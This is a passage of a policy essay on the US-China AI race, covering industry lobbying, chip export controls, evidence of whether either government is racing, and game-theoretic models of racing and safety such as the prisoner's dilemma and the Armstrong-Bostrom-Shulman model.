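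It is also unclear which companies were involved. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites people familiar with the matter who credit Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks with persuading the White House. Musk replied that he and Trump spoke only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not settle whether they did so before the decision. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews. Companies were lobbying on both sides, and the ones that feared falling behind China were not obviously the ones closest to the frontier.

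The victory was also small. The order Trump signed on 2 June was almost identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that one important difference was a review period of 30 days instead of 90. Technology companies had reportedly wanted 14. The objections delayed the order by twelve days and may have shortened the review.

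### One premise, opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that the United States must stay ahead of China, but Anthropic concludes that Washington should tighten its controls on chips, while Nvidia concludes that it should loosen them. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stricter controls.

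The two companies disagree about what winning means. Anthropic's position makes most sense if AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, because every chip sold to China would then help a rival gain that advantage. If AI is an ordinary industry with no finish line, the winner is whoever supplies the most customers. Sacks took the second view, saying that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack". He preferred China running its AI on American chips to China learning to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

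The Trump administration kept Biden's talk of a race with China but reversed much of his policy. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world. It attributes the shift partly to technology executives who had profited as much as they could from the export controls and were looking for markets abroad.

Each company's conclusion suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and China is a large market for them. Anthropic sells access to models, so export controls don't reduce its sales, and they hold back some of its competitors. Since the same premise supports both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, it cannot decide the policy. Officials have to choose between two ideas of winning, and companies have a lot to gain from that choice.

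### Whether the companies persuaded the officials

The companies' access to government is the easiest part to document. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology appointees, was a managing director at Scale AI. Vance worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who spent $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. Biden's advisers came from a different network, which included Schmidt's organisations, CSET and RAND. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. These eight gifts make up about 3 percent of the $239 million raised. They may have earned the donors some goodwill, but they are unlikely to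 have determined China policy.

On whether the argument appeared in company documents before government ones, the record is mixed:

- The Chinese government's plan came before the American companies' warnings, and Esper's appeal to the companies came from the government side.
- Amodei published his entente proposal two years after the first big chip controls, so the essay cannot have caused them. He may have influenced how officials later justified and extended them.
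- Andreessen wrote about Chinese "global dominance" before Trump made American dominance an official aim, but Trump announced that aim before OpenAI's submission.
- Sacks's telephone call came just before Trump's decision in May 2026, although the White House was already talking about a race.

Even if companies had always argued for racing China before officials did, that would not prove they persuaded the officials, who could have reached the same view on their own. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, attribute the narrative largely to state actors and commentators who see AI as a security matter. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that each power's strategy also depends on its own laws and institutions, so foreign threats alone cannot explain it. Companies could still have had influence under both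 accounts. A government that worries about China and depends on private companies for its AI will probably listen when those companies tell it how to stay ahead.

Other research on corporate influence has met the same difficulty. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* links the industry's attempts to capture policy with citizens' loss of influence, with the caveat that the researchers cannot draw a causal relationship between the two. Historians of the race argument should be at least as cautious. The documents support the fairly modest conclusion that companies kept giving Washington reasons to apply its fear of China to particular decisions, especially about regulation, though they did not create that fear.

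The events of September 2026 also suggest that the government was not simply repeating what AI companies told it. When the heads of the four leading American developers endorsed a coordinated slowdown, Trump called their concerns "a hoax" in a telephone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which Huang took on stage at a conference. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. The following month Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing, as The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). By then the administration was using the China argument against some of the people who had helped to spread it. The administration still had allies in the industry. Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, and Zuckerberg had written in August in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation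 and slow geopolitical rivals".

The companies could not control how officials applied the argument, either. If AI decides the contest between nations, a government has good reason to supervise the companies that make it. The White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and in June it banned two later Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. According to Garekar, the ban had to rely on export control law because the United States had no laws specific to AI safety. Anthropic had spent years asking for stronger export controls.

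### Whether the fear is sincere

Many people who want to beat China are sincere, and Transformer concedes that some have legitimate concerns. Their fear does not depend on AGI. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that even near-future AI could help a government entrench its power through automated surveillance and, at the extreme, armed drones and robots. People who expect this from China's government have a reason to want the United States ahead even if no American company profits. The essay adds that some people fear the same of the United States.

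Altman's 2017 warning looks the least sincere, at least to the official who heard it as a sales pitch. Amodei's continued warnings about China are harder to dismiss because he has also asked for outside scrutiny and a slowdown that would bind his own company. Commercial interest and honest fear can lead people to support the same policy, so lobbying records are not enough to tell the two motives apart.

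Whether people sincerely believe the argument for racing China may matter more for the prospects of an agreement than for assigning blame. A company that invokes China for commercial reasons may drop the argument when its interests change, but an official who believes that second place means permanent subjection will not give up the race so easily, and would want very strong proof that China had stopped too.

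The argument has also reached China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but American advocates of restraint face the same difficulty when their opponents quote Beijing.

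## Whether the two governments are racing, judged by what they do

American officials talk about a race with China so often that the talk proves little about what their government is doing, so its conduct is better evidence. A racing government would probably declare that it means to reach some level of AI before its rival. It would take control of its developers or pool their compute, try to slow the rival down, and drop safeguards because of what the rival might do. Pooling compute and dropping safeguards deserve the most weight, because pooling compute is expensive and dropping safeguards is what makes a race dangerous. The other signs are weaker, since declarations are easy to make and a government might slow a rival to give itself time to be cautious.

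### Declared goals

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but the race it describes is to have the largest AI ecosystem, not to reach AGI. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the plan's opening line about global dominance is followed by "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A country could have the largest ecosystem, meaning the most chips, models and customers, without reaching AGI first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, count only two mentions of China in the plan and complain that it lacks geopolitical perspective. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, and want the United States to compete much harder.

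The clearest official call for a race to AGI is still the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts and give the work top priority for scarce supplies, but the Action Plan did not adopt the proposal.

American declarations have since become harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A federal promise to lead in super intelligence may now refer only to ordinary AI.

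China's main policy documents on AI are about using it. The AI+ initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030, call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. This language is competitive, but it concerns factories and services. The plan is cautious about general AI and sets no date for reaching it. In September 2026, China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) described a further shift from developing AI towards applying and regulating it. Some Chinese scholars doubt the returns on this spending. Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that AI investment had raised productivity in the technology sector but hardly anywhere else.

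The most explicit Chinese talk of superintelligence has come from a company. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to AI that surpasses humans. The signs in 2026 that the government shares this goal are faint. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry "respects the U.S. formulation" of super intelligence, but this was a polite remark about wording after a summit. After the release of Kimi K3, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) said that a gap of six to 12 months had largely closed. K3 evidently raised Chinese confidence, but the article was still mainly about the economy.

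### Control of developers and compute

The Manhattan Project put scarce uranium, money and scientists under one authority with one purpose. Neither government has publicly done the same with AI chips. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a single AI platform, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is for scientific research, though, and private companies still control the chips that train frontier models. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that Trump announced in January 2025, is also private.

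Beijing has more ways to command its companies than Washington does. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Since 2022 the state has also steered data-centre construction towards the western provinces and planned a national network to connect the centres. Yet Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI still compete with one another and find their own chips. A government that was behind and racing to build AGI would have good reason to merge them.

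It would also have reason to stop them from giving their models away. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is the largest model that anyone can download, according to the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). If Beijing thought K3 brought it close to a decisive advantage, it probably would not have let Moonshot publish the model for Americans to study. This inference is limited because openness also suits a country that is behind, since free models win users and undercut American companies' prices. Beijing could also end that openness once a model seemed too valuable to share.

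The two countries' resources are very unequal. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, but the national AI fund that Beijing set up in January 2025 held only about $8 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, against 15 percent for China, though its data covered at most a fifth of the world's total. Most of the American spending comes from companies competing with one another, although spending on this scale would look like a national mobilisation if a government were doing it.

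### Measures to slow the rival

The United States meets this test most clearly, although its policy has changed direction several times. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long trend towards tighter restrictions "in fits and starts".

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
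| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would require licences for advanced chips worldwide and control some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China | Looser |
| January 2026 | A new rule replaces near-automatic refusal of H200 licences with case-by-case review | Looser |
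| November 2026 | Data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies come under licensing | Tighter |

The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China may import no more than half as many of the chips as Nvidia sells in the United States, and may not use them for military purposes. The US government takes up to 25 percent of the revenue. Approving these sales is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because a government that expected the next few years to settle the balance of power would not let its rival buy the means to compete in return for a share of the revenue. The approval makes more sense if winning means having the world run on American chips, as Sacks argued.

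Congress was more consistent. In January Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports. The bill included a two-year ban on selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In April the committee approved another bill, to limit China's access to chip-making machines. Mast predicted that without such machines China probably could not make its own chips "for years to come", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

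The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the number companies had requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Almost a third of the approvals were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, testified that "very few" chips had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

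Beijing was part of the reason. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the Chinese government wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, to protect demand for Chinese-made chips. China could not easily replace these chips. Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of what Washington later approved in six months. If the Chinese government had been desperate to reach AGI first, it would have taken every chip on offer. Putting its own chip industry first would make sense if it expected a long rivalry in which Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

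Shipments on the scale of those to ByteDance and Tencent let Chinese developers go on building efficient models, while the full approvals would have let them attempt American-sized ones. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, which is typical of large training runs, 10,000 H200s could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about 12 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute involved. They would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's much larger training run. All 879,000 approved chips could repeat it in under three weeks if anyone could connect them efficiently.

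The November rule addresses a different route, in which Chinese companies rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, where American limits on shipments to China did not apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions this way. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, or linked group of data centres, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. By Nvidia's published figures, the threshold equals roughly 750 H200s, which would take about five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chinese companies now face pressure from both governments, because Beijing wants them to keep their American chips abroad and Washington is restricting their use of those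 chips there.

It is difficult to isolate the effect of the controls. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee declared that controls had "strengthened America’s advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Both men wanted stricter controls, and the public cannot see what the agencies told them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a better witness because he had no interest in praising American policy. He told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Arbel and Tokson argue that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to get more from each chip. The gap between the two countries' models averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025, when the controls should have begun to take effect. The size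 of that gap does not show whether the controls stopped China from catching up or made little difference because Chinese developers found substitutes for compute.

China has used supply restrictions too. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, with case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. It suspended them a month later in a trade truce. Beijing presented the controls as a matter of national security, and they came during a wider trade dispute. They could also have slowed American AI, but as with American controls, one cannot tell from the act alone whether that was the motive.

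### Safeguards

The American government has dropped safeguards and given China as the reason. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies, and Sacks defended the revocation by pointing to DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson quote the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wrote about bringing AI into military systems that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He accepted the risk of imperfect alignment in order to move faster, which is what people fear from a race.

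The administration has also added some safeguards, including the voluntary review in the June 2026 order and a voluntary safety agreement that the White House announced in September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others. Overall, though, the government has moved from required measures to optional ones. It is uncertain how much of that shift is due to China, since Trump dislikes regulation anyway and might have revoked Biden's order without a Chinese rival.

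China has kept its main AI rules. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to follow content rules, and those whose chatbots can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. Keeping these rules shows that Beijing will accept some burden on its developers. But because the rules largely concern content that the Communist Party considers harmful, keeping them is little evidence of how careful Beijing would be with a model that could escape control.

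### The dispute over whether the race is real

On this evidence, the United States is trying to slow China down and has let rivalry weaken some of its safeguards, but it has neither taken over its AI developers nor made AGI an official goal. China looks less like it is racing by every measure except its wish to lead. It has put more effort into ending its dependence on American chips than into reaching AGI quickly.

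Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They find that China is not "obviously talking or behaving", at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They also take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. But their evidence on China is thin, consisting mainly of a handful of articles from April 2025 to April 2026, before K3 appeared. The sales to China also look less generous now that Nvidia has stopped shipping and the remote-access rule is in force.

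Rendall and colleagues fear a race for three reasons. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is that the race might lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would risk fighting a nuclear power over a technology many still regard as science fiction. The third is that the winner might lose control of its AI. Neither state gains if the other's AI escapes, so they recommend that the United States share its alignment research with China even without a treaty. However, techniques for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful, so a government would have to check what it was giving away.

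Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, go further and deny that there is a race to win. They argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the model's success showed competitors what was possible, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines, have been hard to copy for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factory skills that can't be downloaded.

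Mast gives the standard reply in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026): because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". The main question is whether AI speeds up its own development enough that a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity, to prevent that. Their examples come from years when people did most of the research, so they are weaker evidence about a period when AI does more of it. Even if they are right that no such lead is possible, governments can still race for one.

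In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) thinks the AI contest between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", while other countries need only AI good enough for their purposes. Yet he also describes a "rubber-band" effect, in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. As long as that continues, coming first gives even the superpowers very little lasting advantage.

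Dodge and Hochberg hold that the rivalry is real because the two governments want different world orders, and AI is a means of getting them. They argue that an agreement would bind the United States more than China. American courts would enforce it against American companies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies cheat. China is also behind, so slowing everyone else down would suit it. They want Washington to deny China as much as possible and to go "as quickly as possible" itself. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, so the paper is more useful for its argument than for its facts.)

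Their point about enforcement is a serious objection to an agreement that relies on trust. It is a weaker objection to an agreement with inspections that could catch Chinese cheating, although they consider such inspections almost impossible. Their two recommendations are also somewhat at odds. If the United States can hold China back by withholding chips, it has more time and less need to accept risks in order to move quickly.

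### What a secret programme would look like

All of this rests on public evidence, and a government that had decided to race might hide that decision. Chinese decisions are harder to see than American ones, but even Americans did not know how many chips their government had approved for China until Mast's committee published the licensing figures in November.

Secrecy can leave traces, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the lack of papers suggested a bomb project, and he was right. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing, or its leading developers stopped releasing open models, foreign analysts would probably notice within months. K3's release in July suggests this had not happened by then.

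A secret programme to match the largest American training runs would need data centres too big to hide easily. It would be harder for outsiders to learn what the computers inside were doing. A government could quietly reassign part of a commercial data centre, and a programme based on cheaper methods might need only 10,000 chips. The public evidence is therefore stronger against a huge Chinese crash programme than against a small one, and it reveals little about intentions that Beijing has not yet acted on. Public evidence about the United States has similar limits, since companies there keep their strongest models to themselves and the military can classify its work.

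### Countries caught between the two

Most other countries cannot enter a race to the frontier. Späth argues that no state apart from the United States and China can realistically secure every part of the supply chain, from chips to skilled staff, whatever it spends. These countries choose between different kinds of dependence, and open Chinese models give them an alternative to American suppliers.

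The rivalry also burdens them. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Washington fears that chips will pass through them to China. Qualifying American companies operating there are exempt, so a Malaysian firm may need permission for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without a licence. Such countries have reasons to want the two governments to restrain their rivalry, but little power to make them do so.

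### How precautions can produce a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. Arbel and Tokson expect talk of a race to create a security dilemma for both countries. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls provoke Chinese countermeasures and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

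The history of the chip controls shows how two governments could end up in a race without either wanting one. Washington restricted chips in 2022 because it feared what China might do with them. Beijing learned from the restrictions that relying on American chips was dangerous, so it had more reason to support its own manufacturers and find other routes to foreign compute. Members of Congress then cited smuggling and remote access as proof that China was trying to win by cheating, and the administration closed another route. Each step was a reasonable precaution for the government that took it.

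China was already pursuing technological independence before 2022, and had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, so the controls did not start this process. But they have made Chinese behaviour harder to interpret, because an American official who already believes in the race can find support for that belief whether Beijing buys American chips or turns them down. Mast can call buying them an attempt to overtake the United States, while turning them down looks like preparing to compete without them.

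## Game models and simulation exercises of races at both levels

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Given assumptions about what each side wants, it can show when we should expect precautions like the chip controls to lead to a race. The same calculations apply to companies and states, and a small invented example is enough to show where the two differ.

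### One game at two levels

Suppose two AI companies each choose either to be careful, which means testing a model fully before release, or to be fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are fast, each gets 2, because they still split the customers but run a greater risk of an accident. A company that is fast while its rival is careful gets 4, and the rival gets 1. The table gives one company's payoffs, with two variations discussed below.

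| Choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |
| Fast, with a fine of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fast, when racing alone is dangerous | 2.5 | 2 |

Being fast gives a company 1 more than being careful, whatever its rival does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both companies therefore choose fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A government can end it by fining any fast company 2. Being fast then gives 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, in each case 1 less than being careful, so careful becomes the dominant choice. Both companies get 3, and neither pays the fine.

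If one company is in the United States and the other is in China, and only Washington levies the fine, the American company is careful and gets 1, while the Chinese company is fast and gets 4. If Washington drops the fine, both companies are fast and each get 2. If both governments levy it, both companies are careful and each get 3. So if each government cares only about its own company's success, the race is repeated between states even without lobbying, because the governments face the same payoffs as their companies, with "levy the fine" in place of "careful".

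Nobody can fine the governments, though. They can promise each other restraint, but a government that breaks the promise while the other keeps it gains 1. It will keep the promise only if the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss is more than 1. If the loss is 2, detection has to be more than 50 percent likely, and if the loss is 1.25, more than 80 percent. A loss of less than 1 would deter nobody even if detection were certain. The injured state usually has to inflict the loss itself, for example by imposing sanctions or by racing too, and it may be unwilling to accept the harm to itself.

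### When racing alone is dangerous

The incentives change if racing endangers everyone, including the racer. If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, a state facing a careful rival gets 3 by being careful and only 2.5 by racing, so mutual care is stable without a fine. But mutual racing is stable too, because a state that became careful on its own would drop from 2 to 1. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game in the literature.

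Each side's best choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If the other side is careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Being fast is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Being careful is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

Much of the dispute over AI policy is about which of these games the United States and China are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a government certain of Chinese restraint would race, because its payoff would be 4 instead of 3, so trust achieves nothing and only penalties can help. In the assurance game, a government confident enough that the other side will hold back does the same out of self-interest, so inspections and even credible speeches are useful. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is what a distrustful player would say in an assurance game. Trump's "whoever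 wins AI wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma, where Chinese restraint would just make winning easier. Two officials who agree about Beijing's character could still disagree about a treaty if they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control.

### How much danger it takes

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), tries to show that the race is an assurance game even if we accept the assumptions of people who want to win it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that China would then have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, since a limited war might look better than permanent subjection. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its maker if it escaped. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who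 commanded it could overthrow American democracy.

They illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the chance that the other side also holds back is above one in nine, which fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect. Their argument needs these payoffs, but their printed table gives different ones if it is read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first. Holding back would then be better whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.

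But the one-ninth figure depends heavily on the choice of 10, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China will build its own if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. With those numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. Adding the risks of war and tyranny would lower that figure, but nobody knows by how much.

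An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, relates the type of game to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and an uncontrolled AI is worth −*D*. If the winner loses control with probability *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while a mutual pause is worth 0. The pause is stable if *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent, the figure that one opponent of AI treaties thought necessary, only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

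The essay is right that the risk does not have to be overwhelming to justify a pause, but crossing the threshold is not always enough. With the same payoffs, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that puts the risk just above 10 percent should pause only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. At 20 percent, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so even by their estimates a pause might require very strong assurance that the rival will also pause.

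*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models a race in which the size of the prize matters as much as danger in determining what game the countries play. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*. Two careful countries have an equal chance of being first, but a careful country facing a fast one has only a chance *x*. Speeding up against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and an assurance game if it is less.

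For instance, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country would still win 30 percent of the time, speeding up is worth 1.6. Any shared loss above 1.6 removes the temptation, as does a smaller gap between first and second place. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape control, but agrees with Arbel and Tokson that no lead will last, could still conclude that restraint is feasible.

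Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that careful development brings good returns in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, those returns matter less and the prize matters more. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would therefore be hardest to sustain when AGI is close, which is also when the parties would need it most.

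The United States and China are not equally matched, although most of these games assume that the players are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one state a lead and describes a situation called "subversion". The leader is careful because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because the leader's caution gives it its best chance of overtaking. This result counts against the hope that American restraint would encourage Chinese restraint. The same problem applies to Anthropic's promise to delay a model when it has a clear lead.

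The model's "pause" is mild, since a state that pauses can still win. The results are therefore a better guide to careful development than to a complete halt. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the model, a figure based on surveys of experts. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. This may have influenced the researchers' optimism that governments' fear of AI is growing fast enough to make a moratorium rational, though it does not affect the mathematics.

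Sabotage makes the outlook worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models a game in which the United States and China would both gain most from cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition fiercer, whereas repetition could sustain cooperation in the model RAND published about six months earlier. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI.

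### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the well-known AI race models, suggests that a race is more dangerous when each side can see the other's progress, contrary to what Kreps hopes. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

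Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows anyone's capability, *n* teams each settle on a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so more rivals and more enmity both mean less safety.

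When μ is 2, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Five teams roughly matches Ferguson's count of leading companies, and two teams represent the superpowers. With these settings, the race between companies is more dangerous. Merging teams usually reduces the danger, which is an argument for joint projects. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ for AI.

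Knowledge is dangerous here because a leader can then see when a rival is close behind. With full enmity, a leader whose capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Much of this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which leads two evenly matched teams to give up almost any amount of safety for a tiny advantage.

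Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. In their model, "decisiveness" sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 65 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 20. Greater decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Openness lets a state learn that it is far behind and stop cutting corners on safety, but it also shows evenly matched rivals that they are close.

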